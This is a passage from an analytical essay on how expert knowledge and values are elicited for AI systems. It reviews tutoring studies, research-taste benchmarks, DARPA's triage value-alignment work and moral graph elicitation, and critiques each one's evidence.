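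Even where the reply holds, it isn't an argument for hand-written rules. If nurses say that an infant's colour matters, a hospital could put a camera over every cot and train a model to learn which colour changes precede an infection. The model would probably learn a better rule than the nurses could state. The interview would still have been useful, because the hospital might not have bought the cameras without it.

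## Language models given experts' explanations or examples of their work

An ordinary sepsis model can't use a nurse's remark about an infant's colour, but a language model can use advice in plain words directly. Engineers can give it an expert's explanation of how they work, or show it examples of the work and let it find the pattern. If Sutton is right that learning outperforms hand-built knowledge, examples should work better than explanations. Researchers have tried both approaches in mathematics tutoring by online chat, where most of what the tutor and student tell each other is already text.

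### Four teachers and a three-step model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, used cognitive task analysis to find out how experienced teachers respond to a child's mistake. The study involved four mathematics teachers, three with more than eight years' experience and one with six. Two of them read excerpts from real lessons with first- to fifth-grade students and rewrote the tutors' replies. Every week they discussed with a researcher what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The other two teachers then checked the resulting model of decision-making by using it. None of the teachers had to recall past incidents, because they had each case in writing.

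| Step | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the student's error | 7 | The student guessed, misread the question or made a careless slip |
| Choose a strategy | 11 | Ask a question, give a hint or simplify the problem |
| Identify the intention behind it | 11 | Diagnose the mistake, motivate the student or explain what went wrong |

Experienced teachers applied the model to 700 excerpts, recording their three decisions and then writing their own reply. In one excerpt, a student thinks that 15 − 6 is 11. The original tutor answered, "That was a good effort." The expert suggested counting down six numbers from 15. OpenAI's GPT-4, given no guidance, told the student that 11 was correct.

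The researchers tested whether the three steps improved GPT-4's replies. Other teachers compared each new reply with the original tutor's, without knowing who had written it, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).

| Who wrote the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Expert teachers | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, making the three decisions itself | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, given an expert's decisions | 0.83 |
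| GPT-4, without the three steps | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, given random decisions | 0.26 |

GPT-4 replied as well when it used its own decisions as when it used the experts'. It apparently benefited from having to consider the error, the strategy and the intention, rather than from the teachers' specific answers. But the decisions had to suit the student, because random ones made the replies worse than having none. This resembles Dawes's finding that experts are good at choosing what to look at.

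The steps didn't help every model. GPT-3.5 did worse when it made its own decisions (0.16) than when it made none (0.28), and Meta's Llama 2 scored slightly lower with the experts' decisions (0.49) than without them (0.53). All these models date from 2023, and a current one may consider the student's error without being prompted to.

### Tutor CoPilot in live lessons

The ratings came from teachers, not from children learning the material. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built the teachers' reasoning into Tutor CoPilot, a tool for live lessons, and tested it in a randomised trial. When a tutor clicks a button, a language model suggests three replies to the student's mistake. The tutor can edit them, ask for new ones or pick a different strategy from a list.

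The researchers randomly assigned tutors to have the tool or not. The analysis covered 783 tutors, 1,013 students and 4,136 lessons over about seven weeks in spring 2024. Students passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time if their tutor had the tool and 62% of the time if not. Among tutors whom the company had rated lowest, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors clicked the button only about once per lesson on average, and the researchers estimate that using the tool in a lesson raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

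The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year mathematics scores, which the researchers had originally registered as their main outcome. But it was a poor test of the tool's effect on those scores because students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. Students also didn't rate tutors who had the tool as more caring.

A gain of 4 points from such a cheap tool is worth having, but the other tutors had no AI help, so a plain language model without the teachers' three steps might have produced some or all of the gain. As with the CONCERN trial, researchers would need a third group to find out, in this case tutors using the plain model.

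The tutors' messages are a clue to what changed. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often, while those without it gave about 10% more generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" Wang and colleagues had classed generic encouragement as a low-quality strategy, which is relevant to the next experiment, where a different team rewarded replies for being caring.

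### Guidance that a model wrote from examples

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked whether a language model could work out the teachers' method from their replies. They gave GPT-4o 320 of the tutoring excerpts, each with the original tutor's reply and an expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced a list of eight steps:

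1. Identify the student's mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Provide a corrective example.
6. Encourage the student to try again.
7. Check for understanding.
8. Provide positive reinforcement.

The researchers compared this guidance with the teachers' three-step model. They also had GPT-4o write one version without the excerpts and another from the excerpts but limited to three steps.

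In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new excerpts. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics read one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. The scores for its own replies averaged usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, while the scores for people's replies averaged only usefulness and caring.

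| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Teachers' three-step model | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without excerpts | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by GPT-4o from excerpts, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Written by GPT-4o from excerpts, no limit | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The unrestricted guidance written from excerpts beat the teachers' model by 0.246 points in the first study and 0.517 in the second. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Novices who read the guidance scored about as well as the experts, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equal.

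The result mostly held when other models did the work. When xAI's Grok 4 Fast rescored the replies, the pattern was similar. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each repeated the whole first study, from writing the guidance to scoring the replies, and the guidance from excerpts again beat the teachers' model. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' model came out ahead.

Cho and colleagues treat these results as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. In their view, the teachers used knowledge they couldn't put into words, and the model recovered it from what the teachers did.

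### What the scores reward

Most of the advantage came from tone. In the first study, the guidance from excerpts raised scores by 0.448 points for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among novices, the score for caring rose by 0.818 points. The average for caring and usefulness implies that usefulness rose by only about 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

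Under the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the student's effort and ends with praise. About 60% of the replies from novices who read the steps opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". In the teachers' model, encouraging the student is only one of eleven strategies, so a scorer told to reward kindness will prefer the eight steps.

It is doubtful that this improves teaching. The experts set out to improve replies from tutors who were already writing "Good try", and in the Tutor CoPilot trial, generic encouragement was less common among the tutors whose students did better. Praise followed by a good question differs from praise alone, and the trial doesn't show that praise did harm. But nobody has tested whether children learn more from replies written with the eight steps than from those written with the three.

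As a check, Cho and colleagues replaced the eight steps with general tips on correcting students from two college websites. GPT-4o's overall scores with these tips were not significantly different from its scores with the guidance written from excerpts. The tips scored higher on caring, significantly so for one of the two sites, but the guidance from excerpts scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher on usefulness. So GPT-4o got something about teaching mathematics from the excerpts that a general web page lacks. It remains unproven that it got more than the teachers had already explained.

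GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of these replies. It scored the experts' replies only 0.041 points above those GPT-4o wrote with no guidance, whereas human teachers in the 2023 study rated the experts' replies far above GPT-4's. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o is a newer model and Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to penalise giving away the answer. The experts' low scores are still a reason to use human judges for the main comparison.

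The researchers recruited eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics, but only to check whether GPT-4o ranked replies in a similar order to theirs. The tutors rated 40 replies from across the first study, with six tutors rating each reply. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which shows that GPT-4o can broadly tell good replies from bad ones. But the 40 replies were spread over seven sources, including the original tutors, so the check can't show that human judges would also prefer the model's guidance to the teachers', particularly when the difference is a quarter of a point.

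The teachers' three-step model is also based on a single interview study. Cho and colleagues call it the "human best effort", but its makers designed it to describe and label decisions, not to advise beginners. It gives a novice three headings and 29 options without explaining when to use each. GPT-4o's eight steps each include a sentence or two of instruction. When GPT-4o had to fit its guidance into three steps, the result was no longer significantly better than the teachers' model in either study. It would be fairer to have several experienced teachers write a page of advice for new tutors and compare that with GPT-4o's eight steps.

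The experts had also gone through the three steps before writing each example reply, so the interview study had helped to shape the behaviour that GPT-4o learned from.

### Inferring cues from behaviour compared with asking

Behaviour can reveal a cue that an expert would never report. None of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study mentioned the stockings' position, but a tally of their choices showed its effect. Examples of work are also easy to collect where organisations already keep them, as many do with customer service chats.

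However, a model can infer only cues that the records contain. In many tutoring excerpts, the problem the student was working on appeared on a shared whiteboard and not in the chat. Cho and colleagues had to leave out 158 of their 280 test excerpts for this reason. A tutor who glanced at the whiteboard was using a cue that more chat transcripts would not reveal. An interviewer could learn about it by asking what the tutor was looking at. Nurses' charting patterns are similarly limited, since they can show that a nurse is worried but not what she saw.

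Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour, and a language model may give the one it learned from textbooks. GPT-4o's guidance scored about as well as the teachers' model even when GPT-4o was given no excerpts. Some of the eight steps may therefore come from general knowledge about teaching rather than from the examples. AI interviewers similarly tend to add content that the expert never mentioned.

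Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o did more than imitate the excerpts it saw, because its guidance improved as it saw more of them. With one to three excerpts, its replies scored near or below the experts' and varied considerably. With many more, they consistently scored above the experts'. But a model that learned only a tone of voice would also improve with more examples.

Researchers who claim that a model explains experts should test whether its explanation predicts what experts do. They could hide the experts' replies to new mistakes, have one group of readers predict the teachers' strategies from the eight steps and another from the three, and see which group was right more often. Cho and colleagues measured the quality of replies instead. Replies written with the model's guidance scored higher than the experts' own, perhaps because the model applied the experts' method more consistently,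 as Goldberg's models did with the psychologists' judgments. But the guidance might equally describe a different method that GPT-4o happens to favor.

The two approaches work well together. A model could analyse thousands of replies and generate the hypothesis that teachers simplify the problem when a student seems to be guessing. An interviewer could ask teachers what signs suggest a guess, and the researchers could then alter those signs in an excerpt to see whether the teachers' replies change.

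### Two people talking a problem through

A short reply to a student contains little of the reasoning behind it. Companies that train language models also want chains of thought, which are written accounts of reasoning from a problem to a conclusion. Experts who write these alone tend to leave out steps that seem obvious to them. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose getting chains of thought from a recorded conversation between an expert in the field and a knowledge engineer skilled at noticing gaps in an argument.

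The engineer should know enough to follow the expert but not so much that the two share the same unstated assumptions. Working without a script, the engineer asks about missing steps, and sometimes changes an assumption the expert hasn't mentioned and asks what would follow. The engineer decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the answer felt obvious. Afterwards, someone turns the recording into written reasoning, keeping the hesitations and corrections. Zou and Xu argue that choosing the right two people matters more than refining the procedure, and list six traits to look for.

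Their experiment tested much less than this. The two authors were the only pair. They produced 20 samples of reasoning about fiction by talking and compared them with 20 that the same expert wrote alone on the same topics. Three language models rated every sample from 1 to 5 without information about how it was produced.

| Quality | Conversation | Expert writing alone | Statistically significant? |
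|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | No |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | No |
| Use of "what if" reasoning | 1.50 | 1.20 | No |

The large difference in naturalness was almost guaranteed, because the raters had to look for trial and error, hesitation and self-correction, which are common in speech and which people remove when they write. An expert talking alone into a recorder might have scored nearly as well, but the experiment had no such group. If conversation overcomes expert blind spots, it should have brought out more unstated assumptions, and it didn't. Zou and Xu suggest that their definition of unstated assumptions may have been at fault, or that a trained questioner would do better, which is possible but isn't evidence for the method.

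Hesitation also doesn't make an expert's explanation true. An expert can work haltingly towards a false explanation as naturally as towards a correct one, as people do when they explain why they chose a photograph that they didn't actually choose.

The experiment didn't train a model on either set of samples, so it doesn't show which set would produce better judgment. The evidence does suggest that a willing pair can produce 20 samples in about three hours. The six traits and the supposed advantage of selection over procedure remain proposals, because one pair isn't enough to show what distinguishes good pairs from bad ones.

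### Judging research and choosing experiments

The sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, which researchers often call "taste", is a good example of expertise that people find hard to explain. Two tests from 2026 gave very different impressions of how well language models have acquired this sense.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than guessing.

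Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by a model. At first, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues had them discuss their scores in pairs and counted only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% in the final test, which also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, so that figure applies only to unusually clear cases.

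Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

Baig and colleagues also tried giving models an explanation (the scoring guide the researchers had used), examples (some of the researchers' other preferences), or both. Most models did worse with neither. Adding examples to the scoring guide helped some models but not others, and the models' written reasons often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Models in this study had to agree with experts, not just produce something that scored well as in the tutoring study, and examples helped much less reliably.

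A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that in *TASTE* the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models did little thinking and had no web search. More time might help both the researchers and the models. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a different part of research. A model received a fixed problem, such as improving the data used to train another model, and designed one experiment after another. A separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the result, so the score didn't depend on the model's own programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight problems, and the researchers used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

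They measured efficiency by computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours of processor time to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the better of two proposals | Design a series of experiments on a given problem |
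| Standard of success | A researcher's preference | A score on held-back test data |
| Feedback during the task | None | A result after every experiment |
| Best model | 60%, compared with 77% for researchers | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |

These results are compatible. A model in TasteVal can start with a poor idea, see it fail and try another, so it can succeed without thinking like an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. In TASTE, the model has one chance, and its answer is right only if it matches the researchers' opinion. It also has to judge whether a problem is worth solving, which TasteVal's experts and models didn't have to do.

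*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models chose tasks and methods similar to the researchers' but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its source saw the largest gap between the AI proposals and the human papers in expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. These ratings reflect the experts' expectations rather than actual results.

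Nobody ran the projects that the researchers in TASTE preferred, so the models' low scores have two possible explanations. The researchers may see signs of a good project that the models miss, or they may share the habits of a small field. Where projects produce measurable results, funding both proposals in a sample of pairs would help distinguish between these explanations. For safety research on AI systems that don't exist yet, the researchers' considered opinion may be the only standard available for years.

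## Interviews that elicit values

A cue implies a prediction, so an engineer can compare it with what happened in other cases. No experiment can settle a question of value, such as how much a firefighter's safety should count against a stranger's life. If a commander tells an interviewer that he puts his crew first, later fires may show whether he does, but not whether he should, or whether a machine should copy him.

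### A rescue the commander decided against

Suppose a neighbour tells a fire commander that a man may be on the second floor of a burning house. The smoke is dark and moving fast, and the stairs have been burning for ten minutes. The commander thinks a crew would have a 20% chance of bringing the man out alive and a 5% chance of losing a firefighter, and he decides to keep the crew outside.

If he were weighing the risks like a decision analyst, he would send the crew only if

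p × R > q × F

Here p is the chance of saving the resident, q is the chance that a firefighter dies, and R and F are how bad he considers a resident's death and a firefighter's death. Since p is four times q, his refusal implies that he considers a firefighter's death at least four times as bad as the resident's.

A second commander at the same fire might send the crew in, either because he gives the resident more weight or because he thinks the stairs are sounder. Even if both commanders count a firefighter's death as five times as bad as the resident's, the second goes ahead if he puts the risk to the crew at 2%, because p is then ten times q. A model trained only on their decisions couldn't tell whether the two men differed in their values or in what they noticed.

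A fire service can check a commander's estimates against outcomes. If they are accurate, about one in five of the attempted rescues he gives a 20% chance will succeed. The service has no similar way to check the factor of five, and the commander probably never had such a number in mind. If he recognises a fire as a familiar type, his values may already be part of that recognition, so that he sees a building crews don't enter before he has weighed anything. Some values, such as a rule never to leave a firefighter behind, are also hard to weigh at all.

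### Probes about goals and rejected options

The critical decision method can elicit values, but most of its questions about cues won't. The table takes some of the probe types that Klein and MacGregor list and adapts them to the imaginary rescue.

| Question | What the answer is likely to reveal |
|---|---|
| What did you see when you arrived? | Cues |
| What were you trying to achieve at that point? | A goal, which may only be a means to something else |
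| What did you decide against, and what would have been wrong with it? | A practical obstacle or a value |
| Would you have sent the crew if you had been certain the stairs would hold? | Whether the danger to the crew decided the matter |
| Would you have sent them if the missing man had been a firefighter? | Whose lives count for more |

Interviewers need to follow up on answers about goals. A fire commander who says he wanted to stop the fire reaching the roof has named a means, so the interviewer has to ask why that mattered. The commander might say that families lived in the next building, which is closer to what he was protecting.

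Rejected options help reveal an expert's values when the expert could have carried them out. The commander at the overpass rejected a standard harness because it wouldn't work, so the interviewer learns only about the harness. If he had rejected a workable method because it put a colleague at too much risk, the interviewer would have learned something about his values. If the interviewer has to suggest the alternative, the expert's answer is a new judgment rather than a memory of the original decision.

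An interviewer interested only in cues can miss an expert's values. The captain who ordered his crew out of the burning house is an example. By one account, he stayed inside to ask about a man the others thought was missing. The heat and the quiet may explain why he sent his crew out, but not why he accepted a risk for himself that he wouldn't accept for them.

### Matching triage software to a medic

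The largest attempt to put experts' values into software is In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It concerns triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. DARPA (2022) explained that the usual way of evaluating AI requires people to agree on the right answers, and in difficult triage they don't. The programme therefore measures how closely software matches trusted human decision-makers. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes this score as a way to establish appropriate trust in the software.

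DARPA (2023) chose two teams to characterise human decision-makers and two to build the software. One of the teams characterising decision-makers planned to interview medical professionals and first responders about difficult trade-offs, then design experiments based on their answers, according to SeaWaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values*.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) used such interviews and earlier research to choose six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert and saving the most people. Moral desert means favouring patients who deserve it, such as someone injured while helping others. Their definition of fairness includes not valuing people differently because of their past actions. Nobody can fully satisfy both, so software needs more than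 a list of values that experts endorse.

Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios, each with options that showed a high or low level of an attribute, such as moral desert. The researchers then described an attribute to a language model and told it to choose accordingly. *ALIGN* (2025) used the same attributes and gives an example in which a system with no instructions treated a thief first because his injuries were worse. When told to give great weight to moral desert, the system first treated the person who had tried to stop the thief.

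Without instructions, the best model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, matched high levels of the attributes about half the time and low levels about as often. With instructions, it matched high levels 80% of the time and low levels 76%. These scores rose to 83% and 86% when the researchers sampled five answers for a high level of the attribute and five for a low one, and counted those for the opposite level as votes against. But the scenario writers had chosen options whose meaning would be obvious to people. The test shows that a model can follow a description of a value, but it doesn't show whether the description fits any particular medic.

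To build profiles of individuals, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, used psychological tests and invented emergencies. In one, a medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. The researchers turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, which shows how much their choices vary as well as where they usually fall. They compared it with the software's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

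JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 if P and Q are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic chooses to save the larger group 80% of the time. The divergence from the medic is about 0.01 for software that does so 70% of the time and about 0.28 for software that does so 20% of the time.

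A low divergence doesn't guarantee the same decisions. If the medic and the software each save the larger group in 80% of cases, they could make their exceptions in different cases and disagree 40% of the time. The medic's values may be most distinctive in those exceptions.

### Whether medics trusted software that matched them

In a first test with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues examined whether people put more trust in software that matched them. The participants rated anonymous decision-makers without being told which were AI. Closer matches didn't significantly increase trust for either attribute tested, saving the most lives or preserving quality of life. The researchers had asked about 12 questions per attribute, although their preliminary work suggested that accurate profiles required 30 to 50 per scenario.

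After the researchers revised the scenarios, a closer match predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. They then rescored the same answers with a new method, and a closer match predicted trust for both. The new method may well be better, but they developed it because the old scores had given weak results, so this is much weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from a later experiment with 64 military medical staff and four attributes.

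| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects priority |
| Affiliation focus | How much the medic favours patients close to their own unit |
| Personal safety | How much the medic puts their own safety first |
| Search or stay | Whether the medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating current ones |

Closer matches again predicted trust, with correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, but accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants showed a much clearer preference when they had to choose which system to delegate to, picking the matched software over the unmatched version 85% of the time. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the software developers, the programme's second phase aimed to raise this figure from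 60% to 85%. That phase began in April 2025 and also covers cybersecurity.

These results show that medics prefer software that decides as they do, but not that the medics' values are good. People with no expertise have the same preference. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians without medical training. When the AI agreed with their choices, their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Agreement with an untrained person is no reason to trust triage software, so we can't tell from the trust ratings whether the software has learned anything worth copying.

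Software that faithfully reproduced a medic's affiliation focus, or preference for his own unit, would score well on alignment. It could also violate the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A high score is therefore desirable only if someone has already decided which of the medic's preferences the software may copy.

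British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025. It tested merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life, and participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, announced the trial in March 2026 in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, but gave no results.

### Asking people which values are wiser

In the Moment tries to match one person at a time. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead combines many people's values into a single guide for a language model, using a method called moral graph elicitation.

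They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value. The same test could separate a nurse's cues from her values. If she watches an infant for distress only because it may signal infection, distress is a cue. If she would still respond to the distress after learning that the infant was healthy, she also values the infant's comfort.

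The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about what to do about a possible abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they paid attention to when they lived by that belief, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. Almost all participants (97%) produced a card, and even those who began with "Abortion is murder" could usually do so.

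GPT-4 also wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, which ranks a value higher if people judged it wiser than other highly ranked values. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The process took a median of 15 minutes per person.

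Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The arrows formed only one small loop, in which no value comes out as the wisest. The researchers also looked at 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value and one question.

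The stories are the method's weak point. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The near absence of loops may partly reflect GPT-4's ordering of the values, which participants then approved. Researchers could test this by also writing stories with the changes reversed. If majorities approved those too, the arrows would depend more on GPT-4's storytelling than on which values people consider wiser.

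### Whether the interview creates the value

A more general worry is that people don't have settled values for an interviewer to find. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied how people evaluate bets. Given a choice between a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90, many people choose the safer bet, yet they ask for more money to sell the riskier one. People seem to give more weight to the size of the prize when setting a price, and to the odds when choosing. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

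If that is true of small bets, it may be even more true of a choice between two dying soldiers. Cohn and colleagues may have encountered this problem. Participants in their unsuccessful first test often weren't sure how to apply their usual approach, so the next version displayed a score for the severity of each patient's injuries. The expected relationship then appeared for saving the most lives, the attribute closest to that score, but not for quality of life. The score may have helped medics express a priority they already had, or given them one they didn't have. The researchers also changed several other things in that version, so the results can't settle the question.

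Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left with a better idea of what mattered to them than they started with. We would expect this whether the interview uncovered their values or created them. A participant's approval of the finished card does little to show which happened, since people in choice blindness experiments have defended moral opinions that were the opposite of their own.

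To reduce the risk that people make up values during an interview, interviewers can start with decisions made beforehand. A commander who refused a rescue last year can't have formed his reasons in response to today's questions, although he can misremember them. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly argue that people find it harder to make up a value when asked how it guided their past choices.

Another reply is that a value can be constructed and still be stable. McVay and colleagues found that medics' answers to the set questions predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in a less restricted virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the answers did not depend only on the wording. A stricter test would be to ask the same medics again months later, with the patients in a different order and the options reworded, and keep only the priorities that did not change. Cohn and colleagues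 assume that the attributes are stable traits. They treat a medic who turns to the worst injured after saving enough others as still acting on the same value. That may be true, but the researchers need to specify such exceptions beforehand, or almost any behaviour will fit the profile.

One can also accept that interviews change values and see this as a benefit. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that people learn what is important as they face new situations, so a good interview can improve on their first answer. A patient who has talked through a treatment with a doctor may have a better-informed preference than one who filled in a form. But this reply makes the interviewer responsible for the result. A patient will form a different preference if the interviewer mentions only survival rates than if the interviewer also describes life after the operation. A language model that conducts the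 interviews may influence thousands of people in the same direction.

### When experts disagree

When two fire commanders disagree about a rescue, an interviewer should first ask each of them to estimate the risks, because much of the disagreement may be about facts such as how safe the stairs are. If they still disagree when given the same estimates, more facts about the fire may not settle the matter, whereas two chick sexers who disagreed could find the answer by cutting the chick open.

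When experts disagree about values, averaging their answers can produce a policy that none of them would accept. If half the medics would always treat the worst injured first and half would always save the most people, software that alternated between the two rules would be inconsistent by either standard. In the Moment avoids this problem by matching the software to an individual's values, but then a patient's chances depend on whose profile the software uses. Those chances already depend on which medic is on duty, though a hospital might find the difference harder to defend if it had deliberately chosen the profile. In the moral graph, people may accept a third value that balances two conflicting ones. When they don't, the researchers leave the conflict unresolved, which happened about 4% of the time.

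*Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026) proposes a model of disagreement in which experts interpret a situation's constraints through tensions between their commitments, such as tradition and innovation, and over time settle these tensions into stable values. Yuan's example is two imaginary jade carvers, one of whom sees a crack in the stone as a natural feature to follow and the other as a defect to remove. Across 12 types of stone, 68% of the steps in their carving decisions differed.

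Yuan invented both carvers and gave them different priorities, so the figure isn't evidence about real carvers. Yuan calls the model a conceptual framework and acknowledges that it lacks empirical validation. The paper gives no standard procedure for finding tensions in interviews, but it does suggest that interviewers could also ask what the expert felt torn between. To test the proposal, researchers could ask real carvers this question and see whether their answers are better than their past work at predicting how they will carve new stones.

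### Whether skill gives authority over values

Experts know things that matter to a moral decision. An experienced commander knows how often a trapped rescuer draws a second crew into danger, and an intensive care nurse has seen what survival after a severe brain injury is like. Outsiders who set priorities without asking these experts will overlook harms. But this knowledge is mostly about what will happen and what it will be like, so it doesn't give the nurse the right to decide how much a particular patient should value a longer life over a comfortable one.

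People in medicine already recognise this limit. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents that help people plan their future care, notes that when patients can't speak for themselves, policy emphasises following their wishes. It adds that the people deciding for them often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress. McVay and colleagues list supporting a patient's advocate as a possible future use of their approach. The software would then need the patient's priorities, and interviews with doctors would mainly supply the facts.

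Triage is harder because one patient's wishes can't decide who else receives treatment. Professional standards have more authority here than one medic's habits, especially if the profession has debated those standards in public, but a profession can also protect its own interests. A medic has a legitimate say in how much danger to accept, but shouldn't decide alone how the software weighs medics' safety against patients' lives.

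*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that someone deciding whether to hand a decision to an AI should weigh how well its values match their own against how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take. A commander might reasonably prefer software that gives the crew slightly too little weight but predicts floor collapses far better than he can. Trusting a system with whatever problem comes up would require nearly perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs.

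For the burning house, a fire service could use a model to estimate p and q, and interview commanders about dangers that the model leaves out. It could set the limit on acceptable risk in a public policy after consulting the crews who would go in and the residents who might need them. The commanders' past decisions would still help it draft that policy by revealing hard cases that neither group had thought about.
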